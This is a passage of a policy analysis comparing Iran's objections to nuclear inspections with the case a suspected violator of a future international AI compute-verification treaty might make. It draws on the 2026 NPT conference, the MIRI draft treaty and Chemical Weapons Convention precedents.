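The NPT's members met in New York for a month in April and May 2026, soon after the start of the second war, when Iran had an especially good chance of winning sympathy. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that NAM nominated Iran as one of the conference's 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post, and that the United States objected at length on the first day.

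Flatoff reports that Iran submitted five working papers. Iran told the conference that it had used them to ask members to reaffirm an absolute ban on attacking safeguarded facilities and to adopt a plan with dates for eliminating all nuclear weapons. The papers also raised Israel's position outside the treaty, according to the Tehran newspaper Iran Daily. But in what they published before the conference, Iran's diplomats put attacks on such facilities first. *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (2)* (2026), from Iran's Foreign Ministry, argues that any armed attack on a safeguarded facility goes against the object and purpose of the treaty.

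Early drafts of the final document dealt at length with both the attacks on Iran and Iran's undeclared nuclear material. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last draft replaced both passages with a single paragraph in brackets, which diplomats use for wording they have not agreed. The paragraph, which Elbahtimy (2026) gives in full in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, expressed "serious concern" about unresolved non-compliance, called for a prompt return to compliance, and stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Elsewhere in the draft, Iran got general language against attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities, but no mention of the attacks on its own.

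Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on the sentence about Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the strikes. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the document to the members. The conference ended on 22 May without agreement, so Iran's papers produced no agreed text.

The American delegate complained that other members had "bowed to a violator's demands". The conference works by consensus, so one determined member can block a text alone, and the outcome does not show that the others sympathised with Iran. The consensus rule is why Iran could keep criticism out of an agreed document in New York but lost every vote on the Board. Iran was also not the only obstacle. Elbahtimy, who attended, thought that other disputes could also have blocked the draft and that many of the treaty's usual supporters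 had become indifferent to it. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament.

Several non-aligned governments agreed with that criticism. Egypt and South Africa, together with Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, said afterwards that they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states. Their statement supports part of Iran's argument that the treaty is unequal. Like NAM in its own statements, they asked the powerful states to do more but did not ask anyone to excuse Iran.

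### India's votes and American pressure

India is the clearest case of a government voting against Iran for reasons unrelated to the merits of Iran's complaint. In July 2005 President George W. Bush offered India advanced civilian nuclear technology, which required Congress to make an exception to American law. According to the magazine Outlook India, the White House threatened not to recommend the exception when it found India siding with Iran at the IAEA. That September, India voted to find Iran in non-compliance. The magazine's commentator concluded that India had given up its principles "for a technological gain".

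India and Egypt were among the NAM members that voted in February 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council. Egypt did so even though it was one of the governments pressing hardest for inspections in Israel and had no nuclear deal at stake comparable to India's. NAM had therefore already split over Iran when *International Responses to Iranian Nuclear Defiance* (Ogilvie-White 2007) examined its members' response to what it calls Iran's violation of the NPT.

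The deal with Washington does not explain all of India's behaviour. Four years after India got its exemption from the nuclear suppliers' rules, *The Iranian Nuclear Imbroglio and the NAM Summit* (Rajiv 2012) still counted India, like Egypt, among the members that had recently taken positions unhelpful to Iran. India also has little reason to like Iran's comparison with Israel, because Iran could make the same complaint about India. It abstained on the 2009 resolution about Israel, explaining that the text contained elements "extraneous to the Agency". India's abstentions on Iran since 2022 fit better with the view that it was bargaining in 2005, because it no longer needed that favour from Congress.

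American pressure alone cannot explain why so many non-aligned governments supported a resolution on Israel in 2009 and so few have supported Iran. The United States spoke against the 2009 resolution and supported a Canadian motion to end the debate, and it lost both roll-call votes. Many non-aligned governments were therefore willing to defy it publicly over Israel. Pressure may still be part of the explanation, since the United States may have pressed harder over Iran, and a government can resist pressure on one question and give in on another.

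### Arab fear of Iran

Arab governments led the campaign against Israel's nuclear exemption, but some also consider Iran a threat. Five of the seven states that voted against Israel in 2009 and criticised Iran in 2023 are Arab. At the 2026 review conference, Iran and the Gulf states exchanged sharp replies over the war. Governments within range of Iranian missiles have reason to want Iran's enriched uranium found, even if they also resent Israel's nuclear weapons.

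Fear of Iran explains only part of the pattern. Bahrain, Jordan and Qatar did not sign the 2023 statement, although they are much closer to Iran than Morocco, which did. Ecuador and Singapore also signed, though neither has much reason to fear an Iranian attack.

### Members who need inspectors themselves

Most NAM members have the same kind of safeguards agreement as Iran, and they depend on the agency to check their neighbours. If Israel's absence from the NPT entitled Iran to shut out inspectors, it would entitle every other member in the region to do the same. Iran, Egypt and Saudi Arabia could then hide their nuclear work from one another, which would make them all less safe while Israel still had its weapons.

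This interest fits what NAM's members have said since 2003. They want the agency to be the sole judge of safeguards because they distrust the alternative, which is often American intelligence. Eleven NAM countries abstained when the Board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, attributes this partly to their hesitation to rely on information from the United States and its allies. A government with that worry needs inspectors who can contradict the Americans. When Iran closes its sites to inspectors, other governments become more dependent on American and Israeli claims about what is inside those sites.

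Governments rarely cite trust in the inspectors as a reason for their votes, so the evidence that it influences them is indirect. That trust also did not persuade most NAM members to support the Board in June 2025, although the Board's finding rested largely on the inspectors' own samples.

Almost no NAM member voted for Iran's position, and the best explanation is that nearly all of them have an interest in inspections. American pressure and fear of Iran help explain why some went further and voted against it. Members that abstained could still support NAM's complaint about Israel without defending Iran's decision to close its sites.

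### Does pointing at other states persuade people?

Iran's comparison with Israel resembles what political scientists call whataboutism, in which an accused state responds by accusing its critics of something similar. Experiments provide good evidence that it works on the American public. In *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes*, Chow and Levin (2024) tested it in two online surveys of American adults, one with 2,452 people in 2021 and the other with 3,200 in January 2022.

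Each participant read two invented stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government mistreated refugees. In the other, it secretly gave 60 million dollars to a candidate in a French presidential election. The United States condemned the behaviour and threatened punishment. The offending country was Russia, Turkey or Germany, chosen at random. Participants in the first survey then read one of five replies from the offending government: no comment, a denial, or one of three accusations against the United States, which independent fact-checkers in the story had confirmed.

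| Reply by the accused government | Approved of US behaviour | Supported economic sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | 56% | 59% |
| Denial | 54% | 55% |
| Unrelated US misdeed (torture of terrorism suspects) | 49% | 58% |
| Similar US misdeed, long ago | 43% | 50% |
| Similar US misdeed, recent | 38% | 49% |

The most effective reply cut approval of the American position by 18 points and support for sanctions by 10. It worked about as well for Russia as for Germany, so participants did not need to like the accused country. Doubts that the United States was sincere about the issue accounted for nearly a third of the fall in approval, more than any other measured factor. In the second survey, the US government dismissed the charge, admitted fault or justified itself, but these responses often failed to undo the effect.

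These results suggest why Iran prefers a close comparison to a general attack on the West. Participants became less willing to support the critic, which is different from approving of what the accused state had done. A government that abstains on Iran in Vienna may likewise be withholding support from the critic without approving of Iran's conduct. Even after the strongest reply, about half of the participants wanted sanctions.

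However, the results do not carry over directly to governments. The participants were judging their own government, and Chow and Levin argue that whataboutism works on Americans partly because it challenges their belief that their country is exceptionally virtuous. Diplomats from Indonesia or Ghana have no such belief about the United States. Many participants were also learning about the American misdeeds from the survey, while every delegation in Vienna has heard about Israel's arsenal for decades. If much of the effect comes from new information, that part of it wore off in Vienna long ago.

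Iran's comparison also differs from those in the survey because it mostly concerns Israel, a third country, and accuses the United States only of protecting Israel. Iran's complaint about the American bombing of its sites is closer to what the survey tested. Chow and Levin expect similar effects on the public in other countries but tested only Americans. The participants faced no consequences for their answers, whereas a government that votes with Iran may lose American help or weaken the inspections it relies on.

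## How could a suspected violator of an AI agreement make the same case?

A state that shut out inspectors under an AI agreement could reuse most of Iran's argument. Its objections would be stronger than Iran's on commercial secrets, and perhaps on the power of leading states over the inspectors. Nobody has had to answer that case yet, because as of December 2026 no binding AI agreement appears to let foreign inspectors into data centres.

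### What governments have agreed

The Council of Europe opened a legally binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but its parties only report on their own measures. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it, neither of which has the power to inspect.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. In a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments expected to use the dialogue to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. They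 also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Bessent's reported remarks did not mention inspections.

Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, Bessent said in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). An inspector would struggle to verify that promise in a data centre. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi also urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology. A treaty with inspections therefore looked unlikely any time soon.

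### What inspectors would check

Researchers have gone much further than governments on verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) analyses several possible agreements and how states could verify compliance with them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the study, describes the ideal as proof that another state is following the rules, without either side revealing its most important secrets.

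*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of verification for activities that use thousands of AI chips for months. It starts from a framework used by the IAEA and, like the agency, separates checking what a state has declared from looking for undeclared activities. Three of the layers are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

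According to Baker and colleagues, a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. The layers that depend on people could start with little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work. An inspectorate set up soon would therefore rely heavily on human testimony and intelligence, which a suspected state can easily dispute.

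The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This American group expects artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban large training runs, the computations that create new AI models. It measures a run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, and a group of chips by how many Nvidia H100 chips it equals. The largest cluster a member could leave unmonitored is 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

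| What inspectors would check | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Chip registers | Members list the location, type and quantity of chips in every larger cluster within 120 days, and update the list at least every 90 days |
| Data centres | Inspectors, cameras and measurements continuously verify how declared clusters are used |
| Training records | Members hand over code and data before any run above 10²² operations; runs above 10²⁴ are banned |
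| Staff | American and Chinese officials may interview researchers, possibly with the home state watching |
| Suspected sites | Members give access within 24 hours of a request, at most 20 times a year each |

An executive council would govern the agreement and approve inspections of suspected sites. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and they would have to act by consensus.

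### What governments already complain about

Governments already object to discrimination in AI, mostly over access to chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the move, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the disagreement continued after the Shenzhen summit, where Trump and Xi were otherwise friendly.

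China stated the grievance in more general terms in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It declared that all countries, whatever their size or strength, have an equal right to develop AI, and it opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. But China is one of the two leading AI powers, so a weaker state might argue differently.

Europe's complaint is closer to that position. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports and put some EU members in a lower tier than others. The European Commission objected the same day. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply with it. Developing countries have complained more about who writes the rules. In July 2025 the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and Iran, called for putting the UN at the centre of AI governance and for rules that meet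 the needs of poorer countries.

These governments wanted chips or a say in the rules, and none of them was refusing an inspector. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's complaint of "nuclear apartheid" was also about technology, but Iranian officials later used similar language to resist inspectors' access.

### An invented case

Suppose the MIRI draft is in force, with the United States and China on its council. State A is a member with a few small laboratories and no chip industry. State B never joined, and it trains some of the world's most capable models on chips it makes itself.

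A former engineer tells the inspectorate that 2,000 H100s, none of them on A's register, ran for a week in a hall outside A's capital. Electricity use in the district rose that week. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations. At the same rate, 2,000 would need about six days. The council calls for an inspection. A refuses, saying that the hall belongs to a weather-forecasting company.

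#### Sovereignty

A argues that it agreed to open its declared clusters, and that the hall is not one of them. This argument is weaker than Iran's, because Iran's safeguards agreement lets inspectors into extra places only "in agreement with" the government, whereas every member of this treaty has promised access within 24 hours. The inspectorate can cite the article that contains this promise.

A has a better argument if the rules changed after it joined. Under the draft, the council can amend the treaty without asking the other members, and the head of the technical body can tighten some limits with immediate effect for thirty days. A could therefore break a limit it had no vote on. By contrast, neither Iran nor the IAEA can change the 1974 agreement alone. The inspectorate can answer that A accepted the amendment procedure when it signed, which is a good legal reply, but many smaller members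 would probably still sympathise with A.

#### The comparison with State B

Suppose country A, a member of the agreement, is suspected of a violation, while country B never joined. A could adapt President Pezeshkian's line and say that the most dangerous AI is in B, but the inspectors are in A. The inspectorate could reply, as Grossi did about Israel, that B never accepted the duties A did. It could add that members do not reward B for staying out. Under the draft agreement, they must refuse to sell chips to non-members in most cases, and they may even sabotage or attack a dangerous project in a non-member country as a last resort. A could answer that B makes its own chips and that nobody will dare attack it.

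The comparison is stronger here than in Iran's case. Inspections in Iran make its neighbours safer even if Israel keeps its bombs. But Scher and colleagues believe that one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so A's restraint would achieve much less while B carries on. They write that an agreement is viable only if it includes both the United States and China, and an equally capable third power outside it would pose a similar problem.

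The inspectorate's best reply is that a secret project in A would add to the danger from B. A has good reason to demand pressure on B, or to leave the treaty if B will not join, but not to stay in, keep buying chips as a member, and hide how it uses them.

#### The bargain

Suppose that when A joined, the leading members promised to bring B in and to let A buy chips for permitted uses. A says they broke both promises. The inspectorate can answer the complaint about B much as Iran's critics answer the complaint about 1995, since members can promise to try to bring another state in but cannot sign on its behalf.

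The promise of chips gives A an argument that Iran lacks. If the United States blocked A's purchases, A could say that a member had broken the same treaty that provides for inspections. Iran's safeguards agreement is a separate treaty with the IAEA, which promised nothing about Israel. But the draft only creates a presumption that members will approve chip sales to each other. The inspectorate would point out that a presumption allows members to refuse a sale, particularly to a state that may be hiding chips.

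#### Partiality

A suspected violator could complain that the United States and China can each block an inspection of their own sites, because the council needs consensus. No member of the IAEA's Board has a veto. The draft also allows lighter checks at facilities that matter for national security, which would help countries with large militaries most. Scher and colleagues concede that different treatment could hurt the agreement "if it is viewed as unfair".

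The inspectorate replies that the two powers watch each other closely. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any training run above 10²² operations, wherever it takes place, and each government wants to catch the other cheating. This is convincing as long as they remain rivals, but they could quietly agree to overlook each other's violations, and A would have no way of finding out.

A would still have trouble proving unequal treatment. Iran can cite the IAEA's handling of South Korea and Egypt, but a new inspectorate would have no past cases for A to compare with its own. Even if A proved its point about the veto, the inspectorate would still not know what was in the hall.

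#### Danger

A fears that inspectors will help its rivals steal its work or choose targets for attack, and the draft treaty supports that fear. Members must list where their chips are, and the technical body must give the United States and China everything it learns, unfiltered. Members may also destroy AI hardware by force as a last resort. Scher and colleagues cite the attacks on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents. Iran has to argue that inspections might lead to air strikes, but A can quote treaty terms that allow the use of force.

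The inspectorate can offer A protection, because A helps choose the inspectors and they may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. They could count the chips and check the power supply without reading any code. The inspectorate would also warn A that refusing could strengthen the case for the kind of attack A fears. That warning would not reassure A much, but it gives A a reason to accept a limited visit.

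### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

#### Companies hold the evidence

The Iranian government controls the sites that inspectors want to see. In A, a company may own the hall, a foreign firm may rent the chips, and the people running them may be somewhere else. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. They want each state to be responsible for its part, but A's government could truthfully say it did not know what a tenant was doing.

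This makes A's claim of ignorance more believable and any obstruction easier to disguise. A could tell the inspectorate that its courts must first hear the company's objections, and the week's evidence could disappear during the hearing. The MIRI draft puts the duty on the state, so A would still be in breach if it let the company keep inspectors out.

#### No agreed list of AI powers

Many governments resent the NPT's list of five nuclear-weapon states, but they accepted it when they joined. AI has no equivalent list. Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China and leave other seats on the council to negotiation, so a state like A could dispute both the hierarchy and its own place in it.

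The MIRI draft is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because it applies the same training limits to every member, including the United States and China, while the NPT lets five members keep weapons that it forbids to all others. But the draft would let owners keep running models they have already trained, and by mid-2025 companies had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. A could compare this to the NPT's 1967 cut-off date, since both let those who acted before the limit keep the benefit. The comparison is only partly fair, because developers have published many of these models and A could use them too.

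#### Secrets that a visitor could take away

A suspected violator could argue that inspections would expose its AI models to theft. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model, whereas an inspector can measure Iran's uranium without taking any of it. Training code and data are also very valuable to competitors. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a method suitable for road traffic data could be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

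A's worry about secrets is therefore more reasonable than most of Iran's objections to access, and it applies in peacetime. But it is also a convenient excuse, because a laboratory with a banned model has the same reason to keep visitors away from its computers as one with a legal but valuable model. Baker and colleagues suggest that an inspectorate could presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or could treat the refusal as a procedural violation. Presuming guilt would be harder to justify in AI because honest companies also have good reason to refuse. Treating the refusal as a procedural violation avoids that problem, since the inspectorate would not have to claim to know what was in the hall.

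In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) hopes that new tools will make rules on AI credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. If these tools work, a suspected violator would lose much of this objection, but they are mostly unproven at present.

#### Evidence that is easier to dispute

Uranium particles can stay at a site for years, as they did at undeclared sites in Iran. Iran could dispute how the particles got there, but a laboratory could test them again.

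A training run may not leave anything similar. A could delete the model and its records, or move a copy abroad, and the chips would look the same. The draft lets officials search vehicles leaving a suspected site in the 24 hours before a visit, which might prevent the removal of 2,000 chips but wouldn't stop someone from sending a file over the internet. A member also has up to five days to explain itself before the matter goes to the council. Together with the 24 hours for access, that makes six days, about as long as the chips in the invented case would need to reach the banned level.

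The inspectorate would have only the engineer's account and the electricity records. A could say that the engineer was lying for money or asylum, and that weather forecasting also uses a lot of power. Baker and colleagues write that even at declared sites, the available methods often rely on sampling and approximation, so they may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. They also warn that outsiders would struggle to verify intelligence from national agencies.

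That is a serious weakness if other states have to judge A. Non-aligned governments have generally trusted the IAEA's inspectors more than American intelligence, and nearly all of them have refused to vote for Iran. Scher and colleagues' technical body would rely mainly on intelligence from member states, most of it presumably American or Chinese. Governments that abstained on Iran despite the inspectors' own samples would have more reason to abstain on A, and some might vote for A.

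## What would weaken the charge of discrimination in an AI agreement?

An AI agreement would be harder to call discriminatory if every member had the same duties and no single government could block an inspection. A violator could still object, as Syria did when it and Russia denounced the decision by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention to punish Syria, even though the convention treats its members alike. Egypt has stayed out of the convention because of Israel. Equal rules matter more to other governments, which must decide whether to side with a suspected state.

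### The same duties for every member

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, forbids every member, including the United States and Russia, which once had the largest stocks, to make, keep or use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. A member suspected of breaking the treaty cannot complain that it lets a stronger member keep the same weapons.

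Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty already sets the same training limits for everyone, but only the United States and China would decide on inspections of suspected sites. The draft takes these "challenge inspections" from the Chemical Weapons Convention but changes the voting rule. Under the convention, any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Under the AI draft, an inspection goes ahead only if every council member agrees. The nuclear test-ban treaty falls between the two, requiring approval from at least 30 of 51 council members (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

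The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on challenge inspections would answer the charge of partiality better than any American or Chinese promise to be fair. But it would let any member demand to see an American or Chinese data centre, and either government might refuse to join for that reason. The rule is also untested, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) says the OPCW's power to hold these inspections plays a crucial role in the treaty's effectiveness, which can only be true if the threat alone deters cheating.

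### Syria's suspension

In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election and hold office. OPCW investigators had found that the Syrian air force used chlorine and the nerve agent sarin in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017. No member had lost its rights before, according to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021).

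*Why is Syria Condemning The OPCW?* (Al Bawaba, 2021) reports that Syria called the decision illegitimate and that its representative said it showed support for terrorists. According to a United Nations summary, Russia told the Security Council that Western governments had violated the convention's norms and its practice of consensus, and that the vote had damaged the OPCW's credibility. Iran made the same complaint about consensus at the IAEA. Because members had equal duties, Syria and Russia could not argue that the rules were discriminatory, but they could still attack the procedure and the motives of the governments behind the decision.

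The OPCW vote to strip Syria of its voting rights passed by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to OPCW officials quoted by SpaceWar. DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* confirms the count and adds that it met the required two-thirds majority. If equal rules made governments less willing to listen to a violator's objections, fewer governments should have abstained on Syria than on Iran.

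| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Abstentions as share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, April 2021 | 87 | 15 | 34 | 25% |
| Iran, June 2022 | 30 | 2 | 3 | 9% |
| Iran, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | 33% |
| Iran, November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | 35% |
| Iran, September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | 24% |

The share of abstentions on Syria falls within the range for Iran, even though Syria had used nerve gas, whereas Iran's offences concerned undeclared material and access.

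The comparison is slightly unfair to the chemical convention, because all OPCW members could vote on Syria and roughly three-fifths of them belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, which held only two-fifths of the seats on the IAEA's Board in June 2025. If the Board had had the OPCW's mix of members, and each group had abstained at its actual rate, about 45 per cent would have abstained on Iran that month. By that measure, Syria had much less sympathy. But 57 of the OPCW's 193 members did not vote on Syria, and counting them as abstentions raises the Syrian figure to 47 per cent and removes the difference. Some were probably absent for unrelated reasons, so the true share lies between the two Syrian figures. The vote is at best weak evidence that equal rules reduce support for a violator.

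### Egypt's refusal to join

A state can make a comparison across treaties, as Egypt has done. When the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, Egypt said it would not join until Israel joined the NPT and urged other Arab states to do the same, according to an Acronym Institute article. The Jerusalem Post's *Egypt refusing to sign WMD treaties* reports that Ahmed Aboul-Gheit, then foreign minister, later said Israel would also have to join the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. Israel had signed the chemical convention but not ratified it. NTI, an American research group, still lists Egypt as staying out in protest at Israel's nuclear weapons.

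Egypt's main objection to the chemical convention concerned a different weapon, so no wording in the convention could have met it. A state could likewise refuse to join an equal AI agreement because of nuclear weapons or American export controls. Its stated reason might also not be its only one. The campaign group METO doubts, in *Egypt and the WMDFZ in the Middle East*, that Egypt's motives in its regional disarmament campaign are as straightforward as its official explanation suggests.

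Egypt cited Israel as a reason not to join, which broke no agreement and is easier to defend than joining and then refusing inspectors. Its campaign also lost force over time. An Acronym Institute paper described the link between the two treaties as gradually eroding among Arab states.

### Should an agreement wait for the holdouts?

A treaty can keep its members from comparing themselves with a holdout by not taking effect until the holdout joins. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, works this way. It takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it, as Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty CTBT* (2026) explains. The drafters chose states that had nuclear reactors in the 1990s.

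Thirty years later, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was still not in force. According to a declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 178 states have ratified it, but only 35 of the 44 whose ratification is required for it to enter into force. The other nine include the United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran. Indonesia was the last of the 44 to ratify, in February 2012, according to Global Issues' *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty* (2021). The number has since fallen because Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

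The treaty has been useful despite the delay. Baker reports that its network of about 300 sensors is already operating and detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, and that the states that signed are thought to have kept to the ban. But on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect. An AI agreement with the same condition could therefore lack inspectors for decades. Its verification would also depend on inspectors more than the treaty's does, because no sensor can detect a training run from another continent.

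Supporters of waiting argue that a violator's charge of discrimination will no longer persuade others once every capable state has the same duties. States also have a practical reason to insist on equal duties. Baker and colleagues point out that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, since limiting only their own could put them at a strategic disadvantage.

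Opponents reply that a violator will always find some comparison, as Syria and Egypt did, and that waiting for holdouts lets any one of them block an agreement. The Washington Institute made a similar point in 1995, when it judged that Arab refusals had not stopped the Chemical Weapons Convention from becoming a robust treaty. The convention was not yet in force, but its later growth to 193 members supports the judgement.

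The test-ban treaty probably made a mistake in requiring as many as 44 states to ratify it before it took effect. An AI agreement could require ratification only from states whose absence would make its limits pointless. Scher and colleagues name the United States and China. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) would ideally include every state able to make AI-relevant chips, which is still far fewer than 44. Willing states could also waive this requirement and start early, as the Latin American nuclear treaty allowed. A short list would go out of date as other countries caught up, and a member suspected of violations could then object that a newly capable country was outside the agreement. That objection would be reasonable, but the prospect of it would be a poor reason to delay an agreement.

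### A breach defined in advance

A written definition of a breach, with fixed consequences, would answer the charge that the governments overseeing inspectors punish their enemies and spare their friends. The IAEA's Board has no such definition, and its handling of South Korea and Egypt shows how much discretion that leaves it.

Scher and colleagues favour numerical limits because they prevent arguments over wording. They cite as a precedent a 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Yet in the 1980s American officials said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the cap, and seismologists disputed the officials' method of measuring the explosions. A training limit would invite the same kind of dispute, since inspectors would often have to estimate how many operations a group of chips had performed. A refusal to admit inspectors is easier to define,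 because it depends on whether they got in by the deadline.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot expel a violator, but they can take away its rights, recommend collective measures against it and, in grave cases, bring the matter to the UN, according to Syria Direct. These penalties are not automatic, and Syria did not lose its rights until four years after the attacks on Latamenah. The AI draft also leaves the penalty to its council, which can order extra monitoring, demand that a member give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. Since the council decides by consensus, China or the United States could block a penalty against an ally.

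Drafters could make the mildest penalty automatic. A member that missed the deadline for access would lose the right to buy chips, without a vote, until it let inspectors in. This would also punish an honest government with a good excuse, which is the kind of rigidity Carlson criticised in proposals for the IAEA. Someone would also have to certify that the member had missed the deadline, and under the draft that official's superior would owe his job to the United States and China.

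### Who inspects, and who sees the results

Inspection teams of mixed nationality would make a finding more believable to governments that distrust both Washington and Beijing, but they would be hard to assemble. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and every company they name is American or Chinese. An inspectorate that wanted experts from Brazil or Indonesia would have to train many of them itself.

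The draft requires both the inspected member and the member that requested the inspection to approve the inspectors. This protects a suspected state from spies, but also lets it reject one name after another until the evidence is gone. To prevent this, the draft provides for lists of inspectors approved in advance. The chemical convention goes further. A member may object to people on the OPCW's list, but once notified of an inspection, it may not remove anyone from the team. Iran's agreement with the IAEA has no such limit, and in 2023 Iran used its right under the agreement to bar experienced inspectors.

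**Managed access** addresses the fear that inspectors will steal secrets. Under New START, a US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the inspected side opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the contents, so inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design. AI has no equally simple equivalent yet. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computations but could after about five years of serious effort. Their scheme needs special hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked, where computations can run without exposing private data.

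A cover can also hide a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore requires a member that limits access to make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' question another way. An AI agreement could require the same of a government that kept inspectors away from its code.

Barriers between inspectors and national intelligence are harder to arrange. The AI draft has almost none, since its technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to insist on doing their own analysis. But under another article of the draft, members will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, while the technical body can demand a copy of a finished model. The draft does not settle whether that copy goes to Washington and Beijing, and a small state would be right to refuse to sign until it does.

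Cutting off intelligence altogether would leave inspectors with few ways to find undeclared sites. Baker notes that the IAEA has relied on tips from governments to find them. Inspectors could accept tips, keep the raw data private, and give every member the same conclusions. The great powers would lose their privileged access to findings, and a government that supplied a tip would learn no more than any other member.

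A rule on information would not stop a government from hiding a listening device in inspectors' equipment, as American intelligence did in Iraq. It would help for the host country to examine the equipment when it arrives, a precaution Baker lists.

### A promise not to attack declared sites

A pledge by members not to attack each other's declared sites would answer the argument that declaring a site puts it in danger. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, despite later fighting. Neither belongs to the NPT, and their agreement shows that even bitter rivals can make such a promise without agreeing on much else.

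The AI draft, by contrast, allows such attacks and asks members not to retaliate. It also requires members to gather their chips into fewer places, partly because concentrated chips are easier for others to disable.

Scher and colleagues would resist an unconditional pledge not to attack, because they consider the threat of force central to making the agreement work. A conditional pledge would preserve more of that threat. Members could promise not to attack a site as long as it was declared and open to inspectors, with the promise lapsing if its owner shut them out. A state that feared attack would then have a reason to admit inspectors, since refusing them would end its protection.

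A pledge not to attack inspected sites would not reassure Iran much, since Israel and the United States bombed its inspected sites despite IAEA members' resolutions against such attacks. The pledge would not bind a state outside the agreement, and a member could break it. The other members could discourage this by agreeing in advance to cut off chip sales to any member that attacks, but that would not deter a country that makes its own chips.

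### Sharing the benefits

Shared benefits would answer the complaint that members gave something up and got little in return. Developing countries already weigh inspections against benefits. In negotiations over IAEA safeguards, they repeatedly worried that spending on new inspection measures would reduce their technical assistance, according to a history Baker cites.

Harack and colleagues find that deals to hand over chips or knowledge depend on whether the sender considers the risk of misuse tolerable. They consider pooled projects much easier to verify and cite the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union, as a precedent. A computing centre owned jointly by the members could therefore be a better offer than a promise of chips. Members could run permitted models there, but none could take the hardware home.

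The centre would create disputes of its own. Whoever allocated computing time could favour friends, and a member that lost access could claim that others had broken the bargain first, as could a member denied promised chips. The treaty would therefore have to state when a member's access can be suspended, and that the member remains subject to inspection during the suspension.

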